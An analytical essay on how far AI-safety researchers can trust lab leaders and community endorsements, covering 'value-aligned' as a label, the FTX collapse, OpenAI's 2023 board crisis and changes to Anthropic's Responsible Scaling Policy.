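One effective altruist compared this to cryptocurrency. People who work in crypto have thought about it far more than he has, but he wouldn't defer to them about whether it is valuable, because people who thought it worthless didn't go into the business. He would rather defer to smart, ethical people who studied it because they were paid well to, whatever they expected to find. The 2022 forecasting tournament came closer to this than most exercises, since nobody chose its superforecasters for their interest in AI. They saw much less risk of extinction from AI than the AI experts did, but avoiding this kind of selection didn't make them better judges of everything, since they were worse than the experts at predicting AI progress.

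Selection also affects estimates of when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who thinks it is a century away has less reason to work on making it safe, and people who worry mainly about the harms of present systems often call themselves AI ethicists and go to other conferences. Half of the summit's respondents put the date by which AGI is 50% likely to arrive between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the middle half of answers about the full automation of work ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The two surveys asked different questions, and AI advanced a great deal between them, but they also polled different groups of people. The wider field's later dates aren't necessarily more accurate, since experts have repeatedly underestimated recent progress.

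*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that research on catastrophic risk and alignment often meets scepticism, even from experts. People in AI safety can fairly reply that many sceptics have never looked closely at the arguments. Under Trammell's rule, though, this gives the AI safety community's view extra weight only if most of its members started out as sceptics.

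People's views also filter who moves from the field into the labs. Someone who concludes that nobody should be building frontier models is unlikely to apply for a job at a company that builds them, and so is unlikely to see its internal documents or sit in its meetings. The researcher can easily find employees of the lab who think she should join, but to find people who know it equally well and think she shouldn't, she will mostly have to look among former employees.

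## What does the label "value-aligned" tell you?

When the researcher asks about the lab's employee, a friend may tell her not to worry because he is "value-aligned". Effective altruists use this word when they discuss whom to hire, fund and trust. It seems to describe a person's goals, but listeners often take it as a reason to rely on his judgement and believe what he says.

### How people came to use the word

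An early example appears in the comments on *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals*, a forum post about hiring. The post argued that an altruist who doesn't get a job will probably do something useful elsewhere. If she would do 10 units of good in the job and 8 without it, hiring her adds only 2, so a less altruistic candidate who would do 5 in the job and none otherwise is the better choice. One commenter objected that staff with different goals cause trouble, and someone replied that this was an important reason to hire "value-aligned people", meaning people who share the organisation's goals.

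Others used the label more broadly. The Centre for Effective Altruism wrote about building a community of "talented and value-aligned people" and worried that less aligned people could come to dominate it. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the centre, wrote about value-aligned donors who share your values and "general worldview" as well as your cause. A worldview includes beliefs about history, politics and technology, and people who want the same things can disagree about all of those.

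### Cremer's argument

Carla Zoe Cremer collected several of these examples in a 2020 essay about her five years' experience of the movement. She couldn't find a concise public definition of "value-aligned". Her best guess was that people count as value-aligned once they have adopted enough of the community's usual beliefs, methods and habits, including its diet and jargon. Critical thinking is one of those habits, so members can criticise details and still count as aligned. Someone who disputes the basics may seem misaligned, or just a waste of time.

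She traced the preference for aligned people to the movement's main aim. Effective altruists want every dollar and hour to do as much good as possible, and a team whose members already agree spends less time arguing about methods. But the members probably also share blind spots, and nobody will question an assumption that they all hold without noticing.

Cremer thought that three features of the community strengthened this preference over time. First, members resembled the founders in age, education and background and, in her experience, also in politics, reading and hobbies. Second, the community was hierarchical. A few central organisations handed out money, jobs and advice, and people moved between them, sometimes from receiving grants to making them. Third, members greatly admired intelligence. They deferred to a few revered people who seemed cleverer than everyone else, and trusted one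 another more than outside experts.

In her account, these features reinforce one another. Leaders fund people who think like them, and those people see little wrong with the leaders' choices. A member puzzled by a decision, whether he disagrees with it or has misunderstood it, keeps quiet because he doesn't want to look slow. People who don't fit in leave or never join. Outside critics get a serious hearing only if an insider finds their criticism plausible, which happens less often when insiders think alike. Mistakes then go uncorrected, even though nobody has acted in bad faith.

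Cremer had survey data for one part of this argument, the similarity of members' ethical views.

| Ethical view | Professional philosophers | Effective altruists, surveys from 2014 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism (results decide whether an action is right) | 23% | 64–81% |
| Deontology (some duties hold whatever the results) | 25% | 2–4% |
| Virtue ethics (good character comes first) | 18% | 5–7% |

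Members agree about ethics much more than philosophers do. Cremer accepted that they might be right, but also suggested selection, shared reading and groupthink as explanations. A movement that asks people to do the most good will attract consequentialists even if it doesn't pressure anyone to agree. We also can't tell from the figures whether members missed any particular mistake because they agreed about ethics.

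She acknowledged that the rest was mostly her own impression. She didn't know how often the process she described happened, and she asked for better data on how similarly members think. Other members had told her that they shared her worries but feared losing respect or funding if they spoke up. If that fear was common, it would also make the problem hard to measure, because the people with the most to report would be especially unlikely to speak up.

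One person who had worked at 80,000 Hours since 2014 agreed that heavy use of a term as vague as "value-aligned" had major downsides, and had been "moderately on the receiving end". This person suspected the reasons included taking several years to embrace utilitarianism and AI safety, insisting on remote work and having mostly friends outside the movement. Working from home doesn't show that someone cares less about other people. But the person had no better system to suggest and thought the existing one might turn out to be roughly right.

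### A package of beliefs or a minimal goal?

Cremer wanted effective altruists to define the term. In 2023 a group writing as ConcernedEAs tried to define it by how people used it, in *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, an extract from their long critique "Doing EA Better". They concluded that it means the degree to which someone accepts "EA orthodoxy", the set of views that the movement's core institutions generally share and promote. Their list included:

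- utilitarianism, usually the version that aims for the largest total of wellbeing
- longtermism
- the habit of expressing beliefs as probabilities and updating them on evidence
- a belief that history is broadly a story of progress
- philanthropy run by experts along liberal lines
- ranking problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness
- an approach to existential risk that aims to protect humanity's chance of filling the cosmos with advanced beings

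The group pointed out that few if any of these views follow from wanting to do the most good.

One commenter accepted that people often used the word this way but argued that they were misusing it. The commenter considered people value-aligned if they place some value on benefits to others and believe that helping more is better than helping less. Even a socialist who spends his days sabotaging foreign aid shipments would qualify, provided he thinks this is the most effective way to help and would donate to GiveWell instead if he changed his mind about the facts. When someone suggested adding truth-seeking to the definition, the reply was that constantly trying to prove yourself wrong is admirable but too much to require.

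The researcher would learn little from the label in this minimal sense, because it also fits the saboteur, who cares about others but whose advice she should not take. If her friend uses it to mean the orthodox package, she learns more, but mainly that the employee agrees with her friend about a long list of questions.

*CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, by Zach Robinson, then the new head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, comes closer to the minimal definition. He saw the movement's value in asking how best to help others, and in its tools for approaching that question, rather than in any fixed answer. But the researcher's friend may use the label differently.

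### What shared goals are good for

A commenter on *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* defended hiring for shared goals, describing what economists call the principal-agent problem. An employee whose interests differ from the organisation's will sometimes put their own first. The commenter's last boss, for instance, assigned a project they both knew was unimportant to the company, because finishing it would make their department look good.

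The problem is worst where managers can't easily see how good the work is. A GiveWell analyst who finds a fact that makes three months of her own work irrelevant could leave it out, and perhaps nobody would notice. An analyst who cares about the charity's purpose has more reason to mention it. The commenter also thought shared values were especially important in grantmaking, because people who hand out large sums have many opportunities to favour themselves or their friends.

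Supervision is expensive. If checking a report thoroughly takes a fifth as long as writing it, a charity with ten analysts needs two more people to check their reports. Shared goals also make disputes easier to settle, because colleagues who want the same result can argue about which plan will produce it. Cremer accepted this and said that a group would get little done if its members had to keep debating whether the scientific method works.

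The case is much weaker for other jobs. The commenter saw no problem with hiring outsiders for work like digging ditches, where an employer can easily set the right incentives. *Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement* discusses a recent proposal that animal charities should be cautious about using aligned people for work that is easy to monitor. It defines "value-aligned" as broadly sharing the priorities and norms of effective altruism and the animal cause, and concedes that this is hard to measure directly.

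Someone who accepts half the salary has shown that she cares about the work, or that she can afford to, but she may still choose the wrong research. Some people would measure value alignment by this kind of sacrifice. In a reply on *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations*, one person responded to the argument that charities should pay less because only committed people will accept low pay. That person saw no particular reason to think that low pay is the best way to get good decisions about research or hiring.

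Shared goals don't fully solve the problem of the GiveWell analyst, because her manager also needs her to be honest. If she loves a charity she has studied for three months, and the awkward fact would end its funding, she might leave the fact out because she cares so much.

### Five qualities in one word

People who call an adviser value-aligned may have any of five qualities in mind, and listeners may assume all of them.

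| Quality | What the researcher wants to know about the lab's employee | What would be good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Does he want AI to go well for everyone? | What he has given up for that aim |
| Factual beliefs | Is he right about how AI companies affect one another? | Predictions that came true |
| Competence | Can he run a good safety team? | The results of teams he has run |
| Honesty | Would he tell her about a problem that embarrassed the lab? | Times when he told the truth at a cost to himself |
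| Steadiness under money and power | Would he still tell her if he owned millions of dollars in shares? | How he behaved when he had a lot to gain or lose |

Imagine that she starts by giving him an even chance of having mainly altruistic goals. Then she learns that he spent ten years at a charity on a low salary, which raises her estimate to 90 per cent. Now assume that 80 per cent of people with such goals would admit to a costly mistake, compared with 70 per cent of other people. She used to think there was a 75 per cent chance that he would admit to one. She should now think there is a 79 per cent chance:

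0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79%

She learned a lot about his goals from the ten years at the charity, but almost nothing about his honesty. His goals could even make him less honest, because a person who believes that millions of lives depend on his project has a reason to hide its problems that someone working only for a salary doesn't have.

If she needs him to have all five qualities, small doubts add up. If she is 80 per cent sure of each, and the qualities are unrelated, the chance that he has all five is only about 33 per cent.

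Steadiness is the hardest to judge in advance, because most people have never had much money or power. One forum commenter guessed that steadiness depends more on emotions and motives, such as a strong attraction to money or a lack of self-awareness, than on philosophical views.

### The vouching and the warnings

Few people seemed more value-aligned than Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a student, in 2013 and persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away. In 2017 Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, started the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research, planning to donate half of its profits. Effective altruists provided the initial funding and most of the early staff.

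In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered by text to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, who was interested in investing. "You vouch for him?" Musk asked. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, and described Bankman-Fried as "very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well". Musk was asking about a possible business partner, and MacAskill answered by describing Bankman-Fried's goals.

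FTX collapsed that November, and more than $8 billion of its customers' money disappeared. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

In March 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* described what people in the movement had heard about Bankman-Fried years earlier. Four Alameda executives confronted him in April 2018 and offered to buy him out if he resigned. In a planning document, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused to resign, so they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

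According to TIME, at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran FTX's charitable fund, also received warnings. One person told senior figures in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had reported some of this history in November 2022.

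Nobody who gave these warnings described a specific crime or foresaw a fraud on this scale. Other people gave no warning. An early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's influence in the movement, strengthened by his friendship with MacAskill, discouraged people who hoped to work there from speaking out. His reputation therefore made evidence against it less likely to surface.

Another former employee, who had left Alameda after about three months, thought the article made Bankman-Fried's character look clearer than it was. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* describes him as a bad manager who never seemed to prepare for meetings, but says he let this employee warn job candidates against joining and paid for shares that the two had agreed on only informally. The employee accepted that Alameda's poor accounting could have helped people predict poor accounting at FTX.

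### Why success quietened the doubts

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, published in April 2024, MacAskill recalled former staff calling Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return. One reader pointed out that these complaints were all about how Bankman-Fried ran a business, whereas TIME's sources had stressed his ethics, and asked MacAskill to explain the difference.

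MacAskill gave several reasons why he had not been more alarmed. The main investor involved in the 2018 dispute had kept some money in Alameda and saw no need to remove Bankman-Fried from the centre's board, which Bankman-Fried left in 2019. The people who quit had expected Alameda to fail, but it and FTX then made a fortune. During 2022, some former critics accepted grants from FTX's fund or traded on the exchange. One former employee wrote that they had "conceded epistemic defeat" about Bankman-Fried. MacAskill showed a draft of this account to several people who had left or reduced their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

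But the success of FTX seemed to refute only one of the critics' complaints, their prediction that Bankman-Fried would lose money. They had also said that he lied, and a liar can run a profitable company. Even some of the critics seem to have let the failed prediction discredit everything else they had said.

One commenter thought the critics' later dealings with FTX were meaningless as evidence, because staying close to FTX gave them access to its money. This is a fair point about grants, which cost nothing to accept, but less fair about people who kept a large part of their savings on the exchange, since they are unlikely to have done so if they expected to lose the money.

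People had much better evidence about Bankman-Fried's goals than about his honesty. He was a vegan who drove a Toyota Corolla, seemed to take no holidays and planned to give away 99 per cent of his wealth. MacAskill took the car as an honest signal of those plans. MacAskill also knew about the $30 million penthouse, which Bankman-Fried shared with nine other people, and accepted a colleague's explanation that the Bahamas had few suitable places to live. Even if all these signs were genuine, they were about what Bankman-Fried wanted money for and couldn't show whether he would keep customers' money separate from his own firm's.

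### What the investigations covered

Effective Ventures, then the parent organization of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. According to *EV updates* (2023), it found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including the trustees, knew about the fraud. One of the investigators, Halperin (2023), confirmed this and added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues had testified at his trial that only the four of them knew.

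This is good evidence against the most serious suspicion, that leaders of the movement knowingly took stolen money. But they could have mishandled a warning about Bankman-Fried's honesty without knowing about the fraud. Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of crime wasn't the only concern, but it withheld further details to protect confidences and keep its legal privileges, so outsiders can't check how MacAskill and the others weighed what they heard in 2018. The organisation paid the FTX estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

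Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* describes a later inquiry by the British charity regulator, which concluded that the trustees had acted diligently after the collapse. That finding doesn't settle whether anyone should have been more careful before it.

### Investors missed it too

Defenders of the movement's leaders often reply that Bankman-Fried deceived people whose job was to judge companies. Leading venture capital firms had invested in FTX. In March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave FTX a 1.3 per cent chance of defaulting on any customer funds that year. A commenter on *A personal statement on FTX*, which MacAskill published soon after the collapse, argued that it was unfair to expect the charitable fund's advisers to outperform the market with much less information.

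This is a strong defence against the charge that they should have detected the fraud, but a weaker defence of vouching for him. Someone else answered that MacAskill and the people running the fund knew more than investors did about Bankman-Fried's personality and his closest relationships. A venture capital firm can also sensibly back a founder it wouldn't recommend to a friend, because it spreads its money over many companies and can accept that some will fail. MacAskill himself now points out that detecting fraud often isn't in such a firm's interest.

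The signs of confidence in FTX also depended on one another. In November 2021, one member of the community put the annual risk of customers losing money at 10 per cent, expecting hacks or bad investments rather than fraud. By March 2022 they had lowered this to 5 per cent, partly because FTX had survived a fall in cryptocurrency prices, received an investment from the venture capital firm Sequoia and been audited. MacAskill had also found the big investors reassuring. Yet FTX's auditors hadn't been hired to examine its internal controls, according to a report quoted by a reader of *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. People had assumed that "audited" covered more than it did, much as they had with "value-aligned".

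The same forecaster had told someone about several worrying signs, including reckless spending, and later found that the person had forgotten most of them. Several people knew parts of the story, but it was nobody's job to put them together.

In the discussion of *Quick update on leaving the board of EV*, one person argued that rumour mills are not very effective at detecting fraud. Another granted that nobody should have guessed the scale of the wrongdoing, but asked whether people had known enough to start distancing themselves, which is a much lower standard. If a funder thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a donor is seriously dishonest, and then hears warnings that are five times as likely if he is, the chance rises to about 9 per cent. The donor is still probably honest, but a 9 per cent chance is reason enough to ask for proper accounts and to tell anyone who asks for a reference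 about the warnings.

### What leaders have said since

MacAskill has since written that there was "a crazy halo effect" around Bankman-Fried. When MacAskill asked a successful cryptocurrency investor from outside effective altruism about him, the investor said, "He is a god." MacAskill thinks he has been too quick to assume that people are honest because they seem to be on the effective altruist team. He now advises that, without evidence to the contrary, we should expect effective altruists to be about average for their demographic group in traits unrelated to the movement, including the likelihood of committing crimes.

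One commenter thought even this missed the main lesson. MacAskill had suggested that effective altruists follow ordinary rules more strictly than other people do, like a driver who keeps to 30 miles an hour where everyone else does 35. The commenter replied that most of them were already driving carefully, but Bankman-Fried was doing 60 and the people who saw it hadn't stopped him. In the commenter's view, members needed the courage to confront their own collaborators.

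Effective Ventures made its donor checks more rigorous and began turning its projects into independent organisations. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) acknowledged that some people had felt confused, abandoned or betrayed by some of the movement's leaders and institutions.

Better judgement of character might not have been enough. Some people had doubts about Bankman-Fried, but MacAskill had heard only good things about Nishad Singh, who also took part in the fraud and whom everyone described as kind, thoughtful and honest. The former Alameda employee came to prefer checks that organisations carry out by default, without waiting for someone to notice a warning sign and become nearly certain about it. MacAskill likewise believes it would have helped far more to know that FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. He wrote that he particularly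 keeps this in mind when thinking about how AI companies will behave, although recent events had shown him how hard it is to make governance a real check on power.

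## What happened when the AI safety community trusted people at the labs?

Unlike FTX, OpenAI had a working board, and its members included people close to effective altruism. Yet when the board removed the company's chief executive in November 2023, he was back within days. This was one of several times that the AI safety community trusted a frontier lab's leaders or its safeguards, often because a few well-connected people thought well of them. The researcher with the job offer can treat these episodes as a rough track record, but it is limited because it mostly concerns two companies and many of the same people appear in both.

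### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and careful analysis of future policy problems.

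The funder wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

That forecast of OpenAI's importance was right, but readers had much less evidence about the people running it. Open Philanthropy reported that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned" and that it no longer knew of any clear disagreements with them. It gave several reasons for making this grant so much larger than its others in the field, but wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult".

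Open Philanthropy also disclosed its ties to OpenAI. It had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy expected its existing relationships with OpenAI to make communication easier, which they probably did. But because Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano lived together, any good reports they gave of OpenAI were not fully independent of one another.

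Ben Hoffman, a critic of the grant, calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the lab must be getting something else from the deal, namely a respected funder's endorsement. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* remembered the offer differently. Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, would have been glad to have Open Philanthropy involved but wasn't pressing for it, and large early backers often get board seats. This makes a calculated trade less likely, but OpenAI gained the endorsement whether or not Altman sought it.

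Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did. The same commenter thought it hard to show any one director's influence, and wasn't sure what the law allowed people to share. Outsiders therefore still can't tell what the board seat achieved, though they can see that OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and that both advisers had left OpenAI by early 2021.

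### The board that couldn't keep its decision

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. The nonprofit's board still controlled the company, owed its first duty to the mission rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. People who worried about commercial pressure on OpenAI could take some comfort from this.

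On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving the public no examples. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the decision. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

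The people involved still disagree about why the board removed Altman. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that he had withheld information from the board and had several times given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. She said he had also tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. OpenAI didn't publish the full review, so outsiders can't verify either account.

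Judging the safeguard doesn't require settling who was right about Altman. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't make the decision last because they lacked the support of both the staff and the company's largest investor. They also asked everyone to trust them without explaining themselves, while Altman's supporters were speaking freely.

OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. Because this was a fixed amount, its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company acquired more. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the computing power companies use for training had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's supply grew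 at that rate for four years, it would be about 311 times as large, and the pledged amount would be only 0.06 per cent of it.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received its promised share. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Kokotajlo, the forecaster, had left in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. Later that year the co-founder John Schulman moved to Anthropic, and Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left.

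### Backing a second company

After leaving OpenAI, Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, they left partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. The AI safety community largely welcomed the new company, and respected figures encouraged engineers to apply. Supporters had to trust its founders to resist the pressures they had seen at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had pushed forward the large language models that led to ChatGPT.

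Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. He had invested in more than 100 start-ups, including DeepMind, in the hope of steering AI towards safety. He told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". Even at the time he had mixed feelings about Anthropic. He thought it was good to have a lab focused on safety, but also that "this is proliferation". He didn't take a board seat, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries.

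By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". An institute he co-founded had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but Anthropic and the other labs he had funded hadn't signed it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company's policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be building frontier AI systems.

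He later defended the investment in an online discussion, writing that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he hadn't, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He added that his investments pay for his AI safety grants, which the world needs most if AI progresses quickly. He had hesitated because investing signals approval, which was the main reason another member of the community had turned down the chance to invest. But a world in which he had declined didn't seem obviously better to him.

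This argument is strongest for the money. If there was a 90 per cent chance that other investors would have supplied the $124 million, Tallinn's round gave Anthropic only about $12 million more than it would otherwise have expected. The argument is weaker for reputation, because an ordinary venture capitalist couldn't have reassured worried engineers that the company was safe to join. Tallinn thought pointing to aligned investors might have helped with early recruitment, but he wasn't sure.

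The other early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. One critical essay says that Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, advised Moskovitz to invest. FTX invested $500 million in the second round for non-voting shares.

### The belief that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier

Several people who dealt with Anthropic in its early years believed that it would build systems close to the state of the art so that it could study them, but would let competitors release more capable models first to avoid speeding up the race.

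Moskovitz believed that this was company policy. The writer Gwern Branwen reported that a long conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022 left him with a similar impression, that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier but give the public access only to "second-best" ones. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, has since written, citing sources he doesn't name, that Nishad Singh of FTX understood it the same way.

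Anthropic's written statements were vaguer. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it promised to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It had finished training the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. But in the same document it warned against being so cautious that careful researchers would work only on outdated systems. Amodei said in a podcast that month that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than other organisations, but neither this nor the document was a promise never to lead.

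In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as more capable than its rivals. The company has kept releasing frontier models, and in late September 2026 its Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. When a member of the community asked some Anthropic employees about Moskovitz's belief, they replied that restraint had been a strategy for a while but never an explicit commitment.

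That member listed six possible explanations. Moskovitz and Branwen might have read too much into what they heard, or Amodei might have communicated badly, changed his mind, chosen reassuring but vague words on purpose, lied, or deceived himself. The evidence doesn't narrow these down much. Similar impressions from two separate conversations are stronger evidence than one person's impression repeated by his friends. But people who heard nothing like a promise had no reason to come forward. If Amodei discussed strategy with twenty people and each had a one in five chance of mistaking a plan for a promise, about four would have made that mistake.

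Samin also had to withdraw a piece of his evidence. He had quoted an Anthropic employee as saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the front, but readers pointed out that the words were someone else's recollection of a conversation.

One commenter thinks it was probably good that Anthropic pushed the frontier, but still judged that its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. The difference matters little to the people who relied on them. If the company's strategy changed after ChatGPT set off a commercial race in late 2022, its leaders could have told its early backers and the public, but nobody has pointed to such an announcement.

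### The policy that promised a pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy seemed a better basis for trust because Anthropic had written it down. Karnofsky had developed the general idea with METR, the organisation that tests frontier models. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR also warned that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough to contain the risks.

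Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It matched protections to what a model could do, using AI Safety Levels such as ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need stronger defences against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Many people in AI safety were pleased. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post, opened with "Yay Anthropic" and praised the company's commitments.

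Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes that without something like it the company wouldn't have made its models so hard to trick into giving such help. Doing so took work from many departments with other priorities.

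But Anthropic also loosened the policy. Samin lists three changes that it made without drawing much attention to them:

- **Planning for a pause.** The 2023 policy committed the company to managing its finances so that it could afford to stop training. Samin found that this had disappeared from later versions without any announcement.
- **Defining the next level in advance.** Anthropic had promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 protections. It removed this promise in October 2024 and acknowledged the removal only in the change log of a later version.
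- **Theft by employees.** In May 2025, a week before releasing its first model with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed that standard. It no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

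Anthropic gave three reasons for the new version. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the protections for higher levels alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

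The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks from its models, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. The company's announcement of these changes didn't mention a pause.

Karnofsky (2026), who had spent about a year pushing for the change, was more direct in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for this. But he had never considered a voluntary pause a main goal of such policies, and METR's original post had included an escape clause. It let a developer carry on if it thought its rivals' progress was too dangerous, had tried everything else,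 and openly admitted that carrying on was no longer safe.

He also said that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach capabilities for which the old policy required protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide it in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by accepting limits with a similar effect. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to do that alone. Rivals would carry on, and governments might conclude that the company was raising a false alarm, because nobody could yet prove that the danger was high.

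Critics thought the company had kept its promise only until doing so was about to become difficult. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said he had often asked employees about the supposed promise not to push the frontier, and they almost always told him that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Another disputed that Karnofsky's position had been consistent, because he had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

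Karnofsky's arguments may show that version 3.0 is the better policy, but they don't address the complaint about trust. People value a commitment because it restricts what someone can do after changing their mind. If Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause whenever its leaders decided that pausing was unwise, outsiders could learn from the old policy what those leaders intended in 2023, but little about what they would do in 2026. By July 2026, the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed four more versions since February.

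### Samin's case and the replies to it

Three months before version 3.0, Samin published a long argument that Anthropic is untrustworthy. He discussed the frontier models and the changes to the policy, as well as the company's governance, its lobbying and the severance agreements it used that barred people from criticising it.

Samin compared Anthropic's governance with OpenAI's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the company's board. He doubted that the trust would hold up under pressure, and thought the directors it appointed might not even be able to dismiss the chief executive.

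Samin's main example of lobbying was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from the companies building the largest models. Anthropic opposed letting the state penalise a company unless it had caused harm or was about to. By Samin's count, legislators fully met five of the nine requests in Anthropic's letter and partly met three. Anthropic wrote that the benefits of the final version probably outweighed its costs, but still didn't formally support it. The governor vetoed the bill.

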